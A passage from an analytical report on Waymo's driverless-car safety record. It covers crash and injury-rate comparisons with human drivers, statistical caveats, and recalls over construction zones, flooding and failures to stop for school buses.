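The human rates come from state police records for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in busy districts. It also adjusts for unreported human crashes, assuming that drivers fail to report 32 per cent of those with injuries. Without that adjustment, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 per cent.

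The two comparisons agree closely on the reduction in injuries, at 81 and 82 per cent, but they differ in individual cities, so a claim about one city needs figures for that city. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, IIHS found 4 per cent more crashes, from a small sample, while Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. These differences may be partly because Waymo's cars have many minor collisions in dense traffic and few harmful ones, but the two comparisons also cover different dates and use different human crash rates.

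The unit of the crash rate also matters. The United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashed, so the right comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers do look 74 per cent worse than them.

### Which collisions the cars could have prevented

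These figures include crashes that Waymo's cars did nothing to cause. They also leave out some contacts altogether:

| What happened | Treatment in Waymo's comparison |
|---|---|
| Another car hits a Waymo in a legal parking space | Left out |
| A lorry runs into a Waymo waiting at a red light | Included |
| A driver runs a red light and hits a moving Waymo | Included |
| A Waymo hits something it could have avoided | Included, but not identified |
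| A cyclist swerves round a Waymo and falls without touching it | Left out |

Waymo's comparison leaves out parked vehicles and vehicles that made no contact in a crash because police records don't count them as involved. This keeps the comparison fair to both sides, but a claim of zero preventable collisions should include these vehicles, because a car that stops or pulls out badly can cause a crash without being touched.

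The available evidence suggests that other people cause most of the collisions involving automated vehicles. The IIHS study, as quoted by Human Progress, found the automated vehicles "unlikely to be the striking vehicle or primary contributor". They rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Waymo's advantage is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. Its cars were in 88 such crashes with injuries, compared with 169 expected for human drivers over the same distance. That is a reduction of 48 per cent, against 96 per cent for crashes between vehicles at intersections. The figures don't show which vehicle was in front, but each crash normally has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck, so human drivers would be hit from behind in about half of the 169. If Waymo's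 cars almost never hit the vehicle in front, they were hit from behind in nearly all of the 88, which is about as often as human drivers would be. On this rough estimate, Waymo's cars don't seem to provoke unusually many rear-end crashes by braking oddly, but they also don't seem to avoid being hit from behind any better than human drivers do.

The airbag figures fit this explanation. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle involved occurred 0.29 times per million miles, but those that set one off in the Waymo occurred only 0.05 times. In a rear-end collision, the front airbags are more likely to deploy in the car behind than in the car it hits.

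Nobody publishes a count of the collisions that Waymo's cars could have prevented. Waymo declines to assign fault for its crashes because it considers fault a legal question. Preventability is a separate question, which Waymo could answer using its sensor recordings of each crash and the model of an attentive human driver that it used to defend its car after the Santa Monica collision. It could run that model on every injury crash and publish the results, ideally with those from a second model chosen by someone else.

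Insurance claims are the nearest substitute for a count of preventable collisions. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than among human drivers. Insurers usually pay such claims when their own customer is liable, so the result leaves out many collisions that others caused. But the law may excuse a driver who could have braked and didn't, so a collision that led to no claim may still have been preventable.

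Many of the contacts are very minor. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. These scratches and dents would count as failures under a requirement of no contact, but not under a requirement of no serious injury, which Waymo comes much closer to meeting.

### Disputes about the comparison

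Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was sceptical of how much cleaning the IIHS data needed and how little driving they covered compared with the billions of miles people drive. The cleaning does involve judgement, and another team might have kept more or fewer crashes. The objection about size is weaker because, as Waymo points out, the precision of such a comparison depends almost entirely on the smaller fleet's crashes and how large the difference is, so more human miles would hardly change it.

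A better objection is that the comparison is with the average driver, a point Electrek stressed in its report on the IIHS study. Waymo accepts that a sober, attentive driver would be a more demanding benchmark, but says nobody can calculate such drivers' crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

It is still possible to test how much the choice matters. If careful drivers have half as many crashes as average ones, Waymo's 68 per cent advantage in police-reportable crashes would shrink to 37 per cent. If they have a quarter as many, Waymo would be about 26 per cent worse than they are on police-reportable crashes, but still nearly 80 per cent better on serious injuries. The claim that Waymo's cars seriously hurt fewer people is therefore much more secure than the claim that they crash less often than a good driver.

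The serious-injury figure rests on only about three crashes, the number implied by a 95 per cent reduction that amounts to 55 fewer crashes. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give an upper bound of about 0.029 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The count could still rise, because Waymo marks a crash as unknown until it has the police report and can classify it as serious.

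Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Even if nobody had died in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the national rate that RAND used. That national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes fast rural roads, where Waymo rarely drives.

Waymo gathered indirect evidence by simulating its software in reconstructions of human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the software would not repeat the mistakes that killed people in those crashes, but reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

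The comparison also leaves out freeways, snow and, for the most part, differences between day and night. Waymo, which had a lot of trouble on freeways in 2026, says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

### Construction zones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that on 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its cars respond better to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones and into lanes where construction was under way.

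Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, citing two causes: the system sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too high a priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause is a mistake in ranking rules, so a car may make it while following its designers' priorities exactly. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every affected vehicle by 29 June.

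It happened again on 5 November, when three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Kelety's (2026) *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* reports that the company then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

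Waymo said the construction-zone encounters in November involved no collisions or injuries. A collision count would therefore not distinguish them from ordinary, successful driving. Road workers have little protection from a car at freeway speed, so the regulator was right not to wait for one to be hit.

The cars have failed to handle flooded roads as well as construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* concerns an empty Waymo that reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026. In May, Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

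### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo had failed to stop for one (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations that autumn and asked Waymo not to drive while children were being picked up or dropped off. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company had complied and whether it planned a recall.

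NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what others would do. Waymo's cars are programmed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could register itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out. As with the construction zones, one rule had overridden a more important one. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall in December.

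The police had issued 12 citations for this behaviour, and there were no collisions, but that is weak evidence of safety. If those had been the only 12 times a Waymo drove on, the upper bound on the chance of a collision each time would be about 22 per cent. Even a risk of one in a thousand would be far too high near children. Ruling it out would take about 3,000 passes without a collision, and no one would deliberately run that experiment.

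The problem recurred after the correction. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, and its software sent a query to a remote employee in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that the employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while students were boarding. A check of the driving system therefore has to include the people who advise it.

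Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and the preliminary account describes none of them as automated. The Waymo behaved much like the drivers around it, but it broke the law, which a competent and careful driver would not have done.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

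Citations are a poor measure of violations because they depend on a camera or police officer recording the violation and on how many school buses the cars meet, which drops while schools are closed for much of the summer. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars have met since March and how many they passed. If they had met 3,000 and passed none, the rule of three would put the violation rate below about one in 1,000.
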